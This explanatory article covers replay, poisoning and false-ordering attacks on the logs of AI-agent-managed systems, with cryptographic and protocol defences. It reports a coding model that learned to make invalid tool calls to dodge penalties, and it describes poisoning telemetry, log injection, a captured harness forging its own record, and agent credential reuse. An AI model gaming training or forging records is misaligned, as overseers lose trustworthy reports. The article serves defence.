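# Replay attacks, data poisoning and false event order in the logs of AI-managed systems, and how to defend against them

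## What the log records, and the three ways it is made to lie

A log is a record of events in order, with one entry per event. An entry usually holds a time, the name of the program that wrote it and a short description of the event, such as a server starting, a customer signing in or a disk filling up. Administrators use logs to find the cause of a failure, and investigators use them to identify who was responsible. A running system also emits metrics (numbers such as memory use, sampled every few seconds) and traces (records of the path a single request takes through many programs). Logs, metrics and traces are together called telemetry.

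In an AI-managed system, a model acts on that stream of events or learns from it. The model is often an agent, meaning it works step by step and acts through tools. The harness is the software that runs the agent and calls its tools, and in most systems it also writes the log.

Companies already sell agents that look after servers. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running), the agent finds that high memory use is slowing a web application, proposes a restart, and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In autonomous mode, it restarts the application first and reports afterwards. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has released an agent that investigates incidents by reading metrics, logs and code. However, when Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 systems built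 on language models in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, they found that fourteen only advise a human, six investigate without changing anything, and two can change the system they run on. Neither of those two came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

Take a small web shop whose servers an agent looks after. One night its log gains six entries.

| Entry | Time | Event |
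|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:05 | Alert: memory on the checkout server has reached 94 percent and pages load slowly |
| 2 | 02:14:50 | The agent proposes a restart of the checkout service |
| 3 | 02:16:10 | The on-call engineer approves the restart |
| 4 | 02:16:12 | The harness restarts the service |
| 5 | 02:18:30 | Memory has fallen to 38 percent and pages load normally |
| 6 | 03:00:00 | The nightly retraining run starts and reads the day's entries |

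The shop is invented, but the first five entries closely follow Microsoft's example. Real systems also retrain on production records, some of them much more often than once a night.

### What people and models do with the log

Suppose the restart emptied the baskets of everyone shopping at the time. The owner would want to know who allowed it, and entry 3 is the evidence, though it may be weaker than it looks. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under a user's account. But the authorization server, a separate program that issues permissions, has no permission covering that email. The firm's claim therefore fails, even though the interface recorded a confirmation.

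Regulators are starting to require such records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. As Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes a little further and calls for organisations that deploy agents to configure logs so that tampering is detectable.

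In entry 6, the same record becomes training data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model on users' interactions. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of production traffic, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. An early version of the pipeline discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded examples carried no penalty. No attacker was involved, and the model picked up this behavior because the filter had removed those examples from the training data.

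Other operators use more safeguards. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that improves agents from their own production traces, sometimes by rewriting a prompt and sometimes by fine-tuning a small model. Prompt edits can go live automatically, but a human must approve weight changes because the learned judge that checks them can fail silently.

The agent also uses the log to decide what to do next. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of live web applications, two of them shops, and injected about sixty overlapping faults per run. Every two minutes the agent received the accumulated history of timestamped alerts, and it had tools to restart services, roll back releases and patch code. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Part of the difficulty was that between 39 and 76 percent of the alerts, depending on the application,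 fitted more than one active fault. The agent has to rely on timing to tell such faults apart, so wrong timestamps would make its diagnosis much worse.

Past log entries can affect an agent's decisions as well as current ones. According to Microsoft, its agent can respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending partly on its memory of earlier incidents. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent in production that never changes its model and instead updates a stored memory of the deployment from what it observes. A false entry can therefore steer an agent months later, even if the system does no retraining.

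In one design, the agent acts only on what is written in its log. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, builds an agent out of several programs that communicate only through a shared log. One program appends an intention ("restart checkout"). Voters read the intention and append votes on whether it is safe. A decider counts the votes and appends a commit or an abort, and an executor waits for commits and carries them out. Every action is therefore visible in the log before it happens. But anyone who could append a false commit could run a command, so LogAct lets each program append only certain types of entry.

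### Replay, poisoning and false ordering

A replay attack sends a genuine, recorded message again so that the receiver accepts it as new. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *replay attack* describes capturing authentication or access control information and retransmitting it later to produce an unauthorised effect. In the shop, an attacker copies the engineer's approval (entry 3) as it crosses the network. The following evening, at the busiest hour, the agent proposes another restart and the attacker sends the copy. The service goes down, and the log shows a genuine approval that the engineer gave for the earlier restart.

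Poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model that learns from it behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker might send the shop bursts of unusual requests that push memory up, and stop each time just after the agent restarts the service. After some weeks the log is full of restarts that seem to have worked, and the retrained model restarts the checkout whenever it sees that pattern. In a related attack, log injection, the attacker inserts text into a log entry that a person or a model will later read, for instance through the field that identifies the browser. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to poison a live system: manipulating user feedback, poisoning content that the system takes in, and tampering with telemetry.

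False ordering misrepresents the order, time or cause of events. If the harness restarted the service at 02:16:12 and the engineer approved only at 02:20, moving the approval back four minutes makes an unauthorised restart look authorised. If memory use had already fallen by itself at 02:15, giving entry 5 a timestamp after the restart makes the restart appear to have caused the recovery, and the model is then retrained on that false cause.

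The order of entries matters this much because readers of a log infer causes from it, and that inference is unreliable even when nobody has tampered with the log. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted. Their example is a faulty release of a payment service that never empties its cache. Memory use grows, payment calls slow down, the checkout retries them, and the retries add traffic until the shop misses its targets. Restarting the service helps for a while, but only rolling back the release removes the fault. The shop's six entries fit the same explanation, yet a model trained on them would be given only a restart followed by a recovery. Clock differences between machines make the inference even less reliable. Models also get the order wrong when nobody has tampered with the log. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*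 (2026), a study of language models diagnosing cloud faults, has a separate error category for explanations in which the supposed cause comes later than its effect.

Some writers call false ordering "causality fraud", but the phrase has no settled use in the research literature, and a search for it will miss most of the relevant work. *Preventing denial and forgery of causal relationships in distributed systems* (Reiter and Gong, 1993) has more useful terms. It defines one event as causally before another if it happened first and could have affected the other. An attacker can forge such a relation, as with the restart that cured nothing, or deny a real one, for example by hiding that a restart came just before the baskets emptied. Later work on logs uses the terms reordering, backdating (giving an entry an earlier time than its true one) and equivocation (showing different people different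 versions of the same history).

### Hashes, keys, signatures and nonces

The defences use a small set of cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns any input, from one word to a year of logs, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the hash or to find two inputs with the same hash. If the shop stores the hash of entry 3 in a safe place, it can recompute the hash next month and see whether anyone has edited the entry. The stored hash must be kept safe because anyone can compute a hash, and this check would not detect an attacker who replaced both the entry and its stored hash.

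A message authentication code, or MAC, is a checksum computed from a message and a key, which is a secret string of bits, so that only someone who holds the key can produce a valid one. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* specifies a symmetric key, so the sender and the checker hold the same secret. That is fine between two machines that trust each other, but it is awkward in a dispute, because the harness that checks the engineer's approval could also have forged it.

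A digital signature avoids the problem by using a pair of keys. The engineer signs with a private key that she alone holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A valid signature on entry 3 therefore indicates that it was signed by the engineer or by somebody who has stolen her key.

A signature alone does not prevent replay, because last night's signed approval, copied bit for bit, is still valid tonight. A nonce, which is a value used only once, prevents this. The harness puts a new random number $n$ in each approval request, the engineer signs the pair ("restart checkout", $n$), and the harness rejects any approval whose number it never issued or has already accepted. In a log built as a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an entry, every later entry must change too for the chain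 to stay consistent.

### Who attacks, and what they can damage

Anyone who relies on a log assumes, often without noticing, that it has five properties. Authenticity means each entry comes from the party it names. Freshness means each message was created for the occasion on which it was logged, not reused from an earlier one. Order means the entries appear in the sequence in which the events happened. Integrity means nobody has changed the entries since they were recorded. Completeness means every event that belongs in the log is there.

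People confuse integrity with completeness more than any other pair. If the harness never writes entry 4, the remaining five entries can still have perfect integrity, with every hash and signature valid. Auditors have long treated the two separately. Zhao cites ISA 315, an auditing standard under which auditors test whether recorded events happened separately from whether every event was recorded.

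How much of this an attacker can damage depends on what access the attacker has. The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only send traffic, as every customer of the shop can. An outsider cannot access the log directly, but can influence some of what it contains because the shop's programs write entries about whatever arrives.

Someone on the network path between two machines can copy, delay, drop and resend messages. MITRE's *Replay*, a catalogue entry about attacks on spacecraft, describes an adversary who records authentic exchanges, then waits to resend them until the time tags, counters and operating mode are all within what the receiver will accept. A replay against a web shop is easier because it has fewer such conditions to match.

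A compromised writer is a program or machine that produces the log and has come under the attacker's control. Agents make this easier than it should be. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on skill can overwrite, whereas a traditional operating system protects its logs with strict permissions or append-only files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker who takes over an agent could therefore erase the evidence. Usually there is no second copy to check the log against. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. Older security tools don't help much, because many of them assume that the attacker can't tamper with the log or the system that produces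 it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems handle time, lists many that trust the kernel, the audit system or the logs.

The operator is the organisation that runs the system. It holds the keys, the backups and the administrator passwords, and after an accident it may have a motive to falsify the log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) observe in *Agent Flight Recorder* that current monitoring products for agents are designed for one party that both produces and reads the telemetry. This works for debugging, but a customer who is suing that party cannot rely on records it controls.

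| Attacker | Authenticity | Freshness | Order | Integrity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only send traffic | At risk if injected text can pass for a system's own entry | Safe, unless the outsider has obtained a copy of an old message | Slight risk: a flood of requests can delay entries | Safe | At risk if a flood makes the logger drop entries |
| Someone on the network path | At risk if messages carry no MAC or signature | At risk: old messages can go out again | At risk: messages can arrive late or in a different sequence | Safe: the attacker's reach ends before the entry exists | At risk: messages can vanish on the way |
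| Compromised writer | At risk for every party whose key the machine holds | At risk: the writer can skip the check | At risk for new entries | At risk for old entries without a seal | At risk: the writer can leave events out |
| Operator | At risk for every key the operator holds | At risk | At risk, including backdating | At risk: the operator can rewrite the history and seal it again | At risk, and different readers can receive different versions |

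Poisoning doesn't fit this table well, because it can work without any of the five properties failing. When the attacker trained the shop's model with bursts of requests, each entry came from the program it named, at the right time and in the right order, nobody altered it afterwards, and no entries were missing. The memory did fill up, and the restart did help. A log can be sound in all five respects and still be bad training data, so a model that trains on logs needs a different kind of protection than the log does.

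### What no seal can do

A compromised writer also limits what cryptography can achieve. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) presented a method that requires little computation and protects the entries a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. The attacker cannot read those entries, or change or destroy them without being detected. But Schneier and Kelsey stated that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

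Cryptography also cannot prevent the deletion of entries. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that this requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cryptography can reveal the deletion, provided that the machine eventually reports to a trusted one. If a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, the problem mostly goes away, because the logging machine can send each entry as soon as it exists. Their method is for machines that lack such a connection but can still report eventually. The designer chooses how often the machine reports, and it should report more often if break-ins are expected more often.

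If an attacker takes over the shop's harness at 02:15, a good seal protects entries 1 and 2. From then on, the harness can record a restart that never happened or omit one that did, and the seal will still verify. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a coding harness a hash chain over its own record and making it write false entries while it ran. It omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose recorder publishes a fingerprint of the log on a public blockchain at regular intervals, accept the same limit. More frequent fingerprints shorten the stretch of history that an intruder can rewrite, but they don't stop the intruder from writing false entries afterwards.

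The limit applies to whatever the captured machine can produce by itself, and a designer can keep some things out of its reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a human approval carry a signature or token tying the approver's identity to the specific action. If the engineer signs on her own phone, the captured harness cannot forge entry 3, because it does not have her key. It can still restart the service without asking her, if it has the power to do so, but it would have no approval for that restart, only the approvals she signed earlier.

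## Refusing old messages that are sent again

A copy of the engineer's signed approval passes the same signature check as the original, even if the approval is encrypted. An attacker who cannot read the encrypted approval can still notice that the checkout restarted just after certain bytes crossed the network, and can send those bytes again.

Protocol designers have missed this before. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two machines with no shared key obtain one from a trusted key server. Each machine already shares a long-term key with that server. Suppose the shop's harness (A) wants to talk to the checkout server (B). Writing $\{X\}_K$ for $X$ encrypted under the key $K$, the steps are:

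1. A sends the key server both names and a nonce, $N_A$.
2. The key server makes a new session key $K$ and replies with $\{N_A, B, K, \{K, A\}_{K_B}\}_{K_A}$. The inner part is a ticket that only B can open.
3. A forwards the ticket to B.
4. B sends a challenge, $\{N_B\}_K$.
5. A replies with $\{N_B - 1\}_K$, which shows that it holds $K$.

A can tell that $K$ is new because the reply in step 2 contains $N_A$, but B has no such evidence. In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out that an attacker who recorded an old ticket and later obtained the session key inside it can start at step 3. B opens the ticket, finds it genuine and sends a challenge encrypted under the old key, and the attacker can answer it. The challenge tests whether the other side holds $K$ now, but not whether $K$ is recent.

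Denning and Sacco repaired the protocol by putting a timestamp in the ticket. B accepts the ticket only if the timestamp differs from B's own clock by less than the normal clock error plus the normal network delay. Needham and Schroeder published a different repair in 1987, in which B supplies a nonce at the start and the key server seals it inside the ticket. Kerberos, the login system that grew out of this protocol, uses timestamps.

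### Challenges, clocks, counters and tokens

The nonce in the shop's approval requests is a challenge, and the engineer's signed answer is the response. The harness keeps each nonce on a list of open challenges and removes it when the approval arrives.

The number in each challenge must be unpredictable. If the harness counted upwards, an attacker posing as the harness could get the engineer to sign approval number 58, then keep it until the real harness reached 58. Each challenge also needs an expiry time, because an attacker on the network can hold back the original approval. The harness would not yet have marked its number as used, so without an expiry time it would still accept the approval hours later. The method adds a round trip and requires both sides to be online.

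With timestamps, the sender includes the time in the signed message, and the receiver accepts the message if that time is within, say, 300 seconds of its own clock. This method needs only one message, but a copy sent ten seconds later also passes. A shorter window leaves less time to send copies but rejects more genuine messages from machines with inaccurate clocks or slow links. Anyone who can set the receiver's clock back can make old messages valid again.

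The usual remedy is to add a nonce and have the receiver store it until the message expires. It is easy to delete the nonce too early. If the receiver accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds ahead of or behind its clock, a message stamped 300 seconds ahead stays acceptable for 600 seconds after it arrives. A receiver that deletes every nonce after 300 seconds would accept a second copy of that message during the remaining 300 seconds.

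Counters suit a steady stream of messages between two machines. The sender numbers its messages, and the receiver rejects any message whose number it has already accepted. Networks can deliver packets out of order, so a receiver that accepted only increasing numbers would discard legitimate packets. IPsec, a standard for encrypting traffic between machines or networks, solves this with a sliding window. The receiver keeps the highest number it has accepted, $N$, and a row of $W$ bits, one for each number from $N - W + 1$ to $N$. The standard recommends $W = 64$.

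Suppose $N = 100$, and every packet up to 100 has arrived except 80 and 99. Five more packets arrive, all with valid MACs.

| Packet | What the receiver finds | Result | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | The number is above the window | Accept and slide the window | 38 to 101 |
| 99 | The number is inside the window and its bit is 0 | Accept and set the bit to 1 | 38 to 101 |
| 99 again | Its bit is now 1 | Reject | 38 to 101 |
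| 150 | The number is above the window | Accept and slide the window | 87 to 150 |
| 80 | The number is below the window | Reject | 87 to 150 |

Packet 80 was genuine and had never arrived, but the receiver rejects it because it no longer has a bit for that sequence number and cannot tell a late packet from a copy. The receiver must also check the MAC before it slides the window. Otherwise, one forged packet with a very high sequence number would leave every genuine packet below the window, where it would be rejected.

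A single-use token is a nonce that carries a permission. The checkout server issues a random string good for one restart and marks it as used when someone presents it. The server must check and mark the token in one indivisible operation. If it marks the token even a millisecond after checking it, two copies that arrive together can both pass. If the server marks the token and then crashes before restarting the service, the permission is used up even though nothing was restarted. If it restarts the service first and crashes before marking the token, the token can be used again.

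### What the receiver has to store

Each defence depends on the receiver's memory, which a restart can erase and a second server may not share.

| Defence | What the receiver stores | If a restart erases it | If a second server shares the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge and response | Open challenges | Honest answers fail, and the receiver has to ask again | The answer must reach the server that asked, or both must share the list |
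| Timestamp alone | Nothing, but it needs a correct clock | No change | A copy inside the window passes on either server |
| Timestamp and nonce | Each nonce until its message expires | Recent copies pass | A copy passes once on each server unless they share the store |
| Counter and window | The highest number and $W$ bits | Old packets pass if the counter restarts under the same key | Each server needs its own key and counter |
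| Single-use token | Unspent tokens, or spent tokens until they expire | Honest holders fail if the unspent list is lost; old tokens work again if the spent list is lost | Both servers must share the list |

A receiver that loses its list of used values can accept copies of old messages, whereas losing a list of values it still expects only causes inconvenience. After a restart, a receiver that tracks used nonces can keep copies out by refusing any message dated earlier than the restart time plus the clock error it tolerates. IPsec machines normally negotiate new keys after a restart, so old packets fail the MAC check whatever their sequence number.

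Two servers can share a database of nonces, but then every message requires a lookup, and the designer has to decide what the servers do when they can't reach the database. If they accept messages anyway, an attacker has a reason to take the database down. If new entries take time to copy between regions, the same message sent to two regions at once can also be accepted in both. It takes less work to include the name of the intended server in the signed message, so that each server rejects copies meant for the other.

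Storing the nonces takes little memory. A receiver that takes 2,000 messages a second, each valid for 300 seconds, holds $2{,}000 \times 300 = 600{,}000$ nonces at a time. At 32 bytes per nonce, including its expiry time and sender, that comes to 19.2 MB, plus the overhead of the data structure. The receiver should check the signature before it stores anything, or an attacker could fill the store with junk.

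Two random nonces can also be equal by chance. Among $n$ random nonces of $b$ bits, the chance that at least two are equal is roughly $n^2 / 2^{b+1}$, as long as the result is small. For the 600,000 nonces in the store, the chance is about 1 in 100 million with 64 bits and about $5 \times 10^{-28}$ with 128 bits. A store that never deleted anything would have a 50% chance of a 64-bit collision after about five billion nonces, which takes 29 days at this rate.

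If two nonces collide in a nonce store, the receiver rejects one honest message. A collision is more serious in a challenge scheme, because an attacker who has recorded earlier answers could replay the one that matches a repeated challenge. A 128-bit nonce is worth the extra eight bytes.

### Early data in TLS 1.3

Designers sometimes give up replay protection on purpose. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, saves a round trip by letting a returning client send data in its first message, before the server has replied. In a normal handshake, the server contributes a random value that goes into the session's keys, so an attacker can't replay a recorded session later. The client sends early data before that value exists, and the standard doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't replay it on another connection.

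The standard describes partial defences: session tickets that work only once, a record of recent opening messages, and a check on the age of each opening message. After starting up, a server that relies on such a record should refuse early data until its recording window no longer includes any time before it started.

Even if each data centre keeps a perfect record of the messages it has received, a request can still run twice. Suppose an attacker copies a client's opening message to two data centres. The first accepts the early data and acts on it, but the attacker blocks its reply. The second refuses the early data and asks for a full handshake. The client completes that handshake and, having heard nothing about its request, sends it again, so the request runs a second time. Applications should therefore send only requests that are harmless to repeat, such as fetching a page, as early data.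 A call to restart a server should wait for the full handshake.

### What the agent protocols require

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent hand tasks to another. Neither protocol requires a receiver to reject every message it has already received.

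MCP did not specify how servers should refresh, revoke or limit the reuse of access tokens. In its May guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency warned that these gaps could lead to message replay. It recommended that messages carry an expiry time and replay-protection data.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol added replay rules for one kind of exchange, described in its *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). Suppose a tool server needs to ask the user a question in the middle of a call, such as "Delete 3 files?" It ends the call and returns the question with a string called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to resume. The client asks the user, then makes the call again with the answer and the string. Any server in a group can continue the work, because the new request contains the necessary information.

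The client could alter that string or send it twice, so the specification tells servers to treat it as attacker-controlled. If the string affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect its integrity, for instance with a MAC. To guard against replay, the server "should" also include the authenticated user, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request (such as the method name and a hash of its important parameters) in the protected string, and check them when the string is returned. The Model Context Protocol's own Python library performs all three checks.

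These checks stop another user from using the string and stop anyone from attaching it to a different request, but the same user's client can still send the same string for the same call a minute later. The specification acknowledges this, and a server that needs each string to be used only once must enforce that with its own records. The server can't detect the reuse from the request numbers, because the retry must carry a different number from the original call.

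SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators. Several add-ons supply the replay protection that the protocol leaves out. A Microsoft toolkit adds a MAC and a unique nonce to every signed MCP message and rejects duplicates. The Rust library *agentmesh 3.7.0* reserves each nonce with an expiry time. Sharif's *MCPS* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes wrapping ordinary MCP messages in a signed envelope with a nonce and a timestamp. These add-ons protect only servers whose operators install and require them.

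A2A leaves the handling of replayed messages mostly to the receiving agent. Each message has an identifier, which the agent may use to detect duplicates but need not. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that agents must attempt to deliver each notification about a task's progress at least once and may deliver it more than once, so the receiving program has to tolerate repeats. Ghumare also warns that tasks are stored in memory by default. If an agent checks for duplicates there, it will treat a repeated message as new after a restart.

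In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analyzed the security of A2A and found eleven flaws, none of them plain message replay. With the help of language models, they turned the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, searched it for attacks, and reviewed the candidates by hand. Their results are weak evidence that A2A resists replay, because they left out attackers on the network and considered only authenticated participants who follow every rule, including the optional ones.

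The flaw closest to replay lets a malicious agent reuse a credential meant for another agent. A user gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to agent B, which passes part of that to agent C. C needs a credential, and its request goes back up the chain to the user without any record of which agent asked. If the credential is then sent down through B, a malicious B can keep a copy and use it again for other purposes. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the delegation chain, and credentials that work only for the intended recipient and only with proof that the sender holds a particular key. B's copy would then be useless without that key. In their formal model of the chain, the attack succeeded until they added the signed record.

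### Honest retries and re-planned actions

Agents make replay harder to recognise because they have legitimate reasons to repeat requests. Suppose the shop's harness sends a signed request to restart the checkout. The service restarts, but the reply is lost. After ten seconds the harness sends the same bytes again, and the checkout server rejects them as a replay because the nonce is already in its store. The harness reports an error to the agent, which concludes that the restart failed and issues a new request with a new nonce. The server accepts it, and every customer loses their basket for the second time. The replay check worked as designed both times, but rejecting the retry helped cause the second restart.

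The Agent Control Protocol, a checkpoint between an agent and its tools, gives each request a risk score instead of using nonces. It allows requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person, and blocks those that score 70 or more. If an agent makes three requests for the same action on the same resource within five minutes, the next one scores 15 points more. After three denials, the protocol temporarily blocks the agent. Fernandez (2026) tested four cases in *Agent Control Protocol*.

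| Case | Requests | Sent to a person | Denied | Blocked after denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, a different resource each time | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same transfer repeated in sequence | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The same transfer from five workers at once | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| The same transfer with a slightly different account each time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Fernandez calls the last three cases replays, but every request had its own signature and challenge value, so a nonce store would have accepted all of them. The experiment therefore tested repeated actions, the problem that re-planning causes, but not copied messages. The transfer also had a score of 55 from the start, so even the first request for it went to a person.

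In another of Fernandez's experiments, an agent made 500 identical requests, each with a risk score of 35, and the first two went through before the checkpoint reacted. A single copy of a low-risk request could therefore succeed. Fernandez describes replay resistance as bounded and lists nonces as a future extension. Counting repeated actions and rejecting repeated messages detect different problems, so a system with agents could use both.

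Neither of them tells the server whether a repeated restart is wanted. An idempotency key does, if the caller chooses it well. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The caller gives each intended action a key and sends the same key with every attempt. The server works as follows:

1. It checks the caller's identity and looks up the key.
2. If the key is new, it records the key with a hash of the request, marks it as in progress, and performs the action.
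3. It stores the result beside the key.
4. If the same key arrives again with the same request, it returns the stored result without acting again.
5. If the same key arrives with a different request, it returns an error.

With this scheme, the harness can put a new nonce on each transmission of a request and the same idempotency key on all of them. The nonce store still rejects an attacker's copy of any transmission, while the harness's own retry gets the response that the network lost. Clix, a service that accepts A2A messages, reads the idempotency key from a header, or uses the message identifier if the header has no key. If a key is repeated with the same request body, Clix returns the stored response.

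The message identifier lets the receiver recognize a plain retry. If the agent plans again and writes a new message, the receiver can recognize the repeated action only if the harness attaches the old key. The harness should therefore create the key when the action first enters the plan, and keep it outside the model's text. Choosing the key's scope takes judgment. A key made from "incident 731, restart checkout" prevents a duplicate restart during that incident, but it also blocks a second restart that the incident needs. Making a new key for each plan does not stop an agent that plans again from repeating the action. Keys also expire, so an agent that resumes a task after the server has deleted the key can repeat the action.

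If the server crashes during step 2, the key stays marked as in progress whether or not the restart happened. The server then has to check the service itself before trying again, for example by looking at when the service's process started.

Retries also affect the log. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) notes that one operation with two round trips normally appears as two requests in the access log, and recommends a shared identifier to group them. Without one, an investigator or a model trained on the log could count one restart as two. The entry should leave out `requestState`, because Körbächer points out that the string can work as a permission for whoever holds it, and anyone who found it in the log could try to replay it.

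### Approvals for one exact action

Each approval must be tied to one exact action, because an agent that plans again may propose a different one. If the engineer's signed message contains only the word "approved", the harness could attach it to any later proposal. Her phone therefore shows her the full action and computes a hash $h$ of the tool's name, every argument, the target and the requesting agent. She then signs $h$ together with the harness's nonce and an expiry time. The server that carries out the restart recomputes the hash from the request it receives, and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. The phone has to compute $h$ itself, because otherwise a captured harness could show her one action and get her signature on the hash of another.

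In Körbächer's example of a server without such protection, the server stores its progress as readable text: step 1, delete files a, b and c. A malicious client changes this to step 2, with the system's password file as the target, and sends it back. The server resumes after the confirmation step, as if the user had agreed to the deletion. A MAC prevents this edit, and a hash of the original arguments prevents a client from attaching an unaltered confirmation to a different call. For destructive operations, Körbächer adds a nonce that the server accepts only once, which requires persistent storage only for those operations.

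The MCP rule mentions a hash of the "salient" parameters, so the developer has to decide which ones matter. If the hash covers the number of files but not their names, the confirmation "Delete 3 files?" is valid for any three files. The two sides also need one standard way to write the arguments, because changing their order changes the hash and would make a legitimate request fail. Fernandez's protocol uses a published standard for this. An argument such as "the latest release" can also refer to a different version by the time the action runs, so the approval should name the exact version.

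The approval's nonce can also serve as the idempotency key. When the checkout server first receives the approved restart, it records the nonce, performs the restart and stores the result. If the harness retries with the same approval and arguments, the server returns the stored result. If the agent changes its plan and wants to restart the payment service as well, the hash no longer matches and the engineer has to decide again. A2A has a similar rule for tasks that pause for permission. Ghumare explains that an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task.

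This protection depends on where the check takes place. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual design without experimental results, lists three conditions for guaranteeing that every action carries a verified authorization: every path to execution has a correct checkpoint, nobody has stolen the keys, and the executed action is identical to the verified one. In the shop, the first condition fails if the harness verifies the approval and then restarts the service with its own administrator password, because a captured harness can skip the check. The checkout server should therefore verify the approval itself and refuse restart commands that arrive by any other route.

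## Detecting recorded sensor readings played back to a controller

Nonces and signatures protect the commands sent to a machine, but a controller also depends on readings from its sensors, and an attacker can replay those too. Suppose the web shop keeps its servers in a room where a controller adjusts the cooling once a minute. An attacker records several hours of normal temperatures, then turns the cooling off and feeds the recording to the controller. The room heats up while the operators' screens and the log show normal temperatures. Sinopoli, in the abstract of a *TRUST Security Seminar*, compared this attack to intruders recording a security video and replaying it during a break-in. The attacker doesn't need to know how the room or the controller works.

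### Stuxnet

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed its code together with the plant's design. An early version, uploaded to a virus-scanning site in 2007, infected the Siemens controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It placed itself between the plant's control program and the controllers' electrical inputs and outputs.

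Once triggered, the code recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them in a loop to the control program, and through it to the control-room screens. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not leave. The control program kept running on the looped values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The exhaust valves, which should have released the pressure, had separate pressure controllers. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code falsified the calibration of those controllers' sensors so that any pressure registered as normal.

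Stuxnet's later and simpler attack changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. Langner found that it suspended the control program, so the controller's memory kept the speeds from just before the attack, and any screen that read them would have shown normal operation. Many accounts say this attack replayed recorded readings, but Langner found that it did not. It is unclear how much damage either attack did, because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

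Noisy sensor readings almost never repeat exactly over a long stretch, so a program that searched the log for repeated stretches could catch a recording played back unchanged. An attacker can avoid this by adding a little noise to the copy.

### Why an ordinary anomaly detector misses it

Many control systems have a detector that predicts each reading and checks how far off the prediction was. Let $y_k$ be the temperature of the server room at minute $k$, in degrees above its target, and let $u_k$ be the controller's command. A simple model of the room is

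$$y_{k+1} = a\,y_k + b\,u_k + e_k$$

Here $a$ is the share of the current deviation that remains a minute later, $b$ is how strongly a command moves the temperature, and $e_k$ is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance $q$. The controller corrects the deviation with the command $u_k = -\ell y_k$, where $\ell$ sets how strong the correction is. For simplicity, we assume the thermometer is exact.

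The detector predicts $\hat y_{k+1} = a y_k + b u_k$ and computes the residual $r_{k+1} = y_{k+1} - \hat y_{k+1}$, which in normal operation is just $e_k$. It then adds up the last $T$ squared residuals, each divided by the variance it should have:

$$g_k = \sum_{i=k-T+1}^{k} \frac{r_i^2}{q}$$

Each term averages 1, so $g_k$ averages $T$. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, $g_k$ follows a chi-square distribution with $T$ degrees of freedom, and the designer can look up the threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

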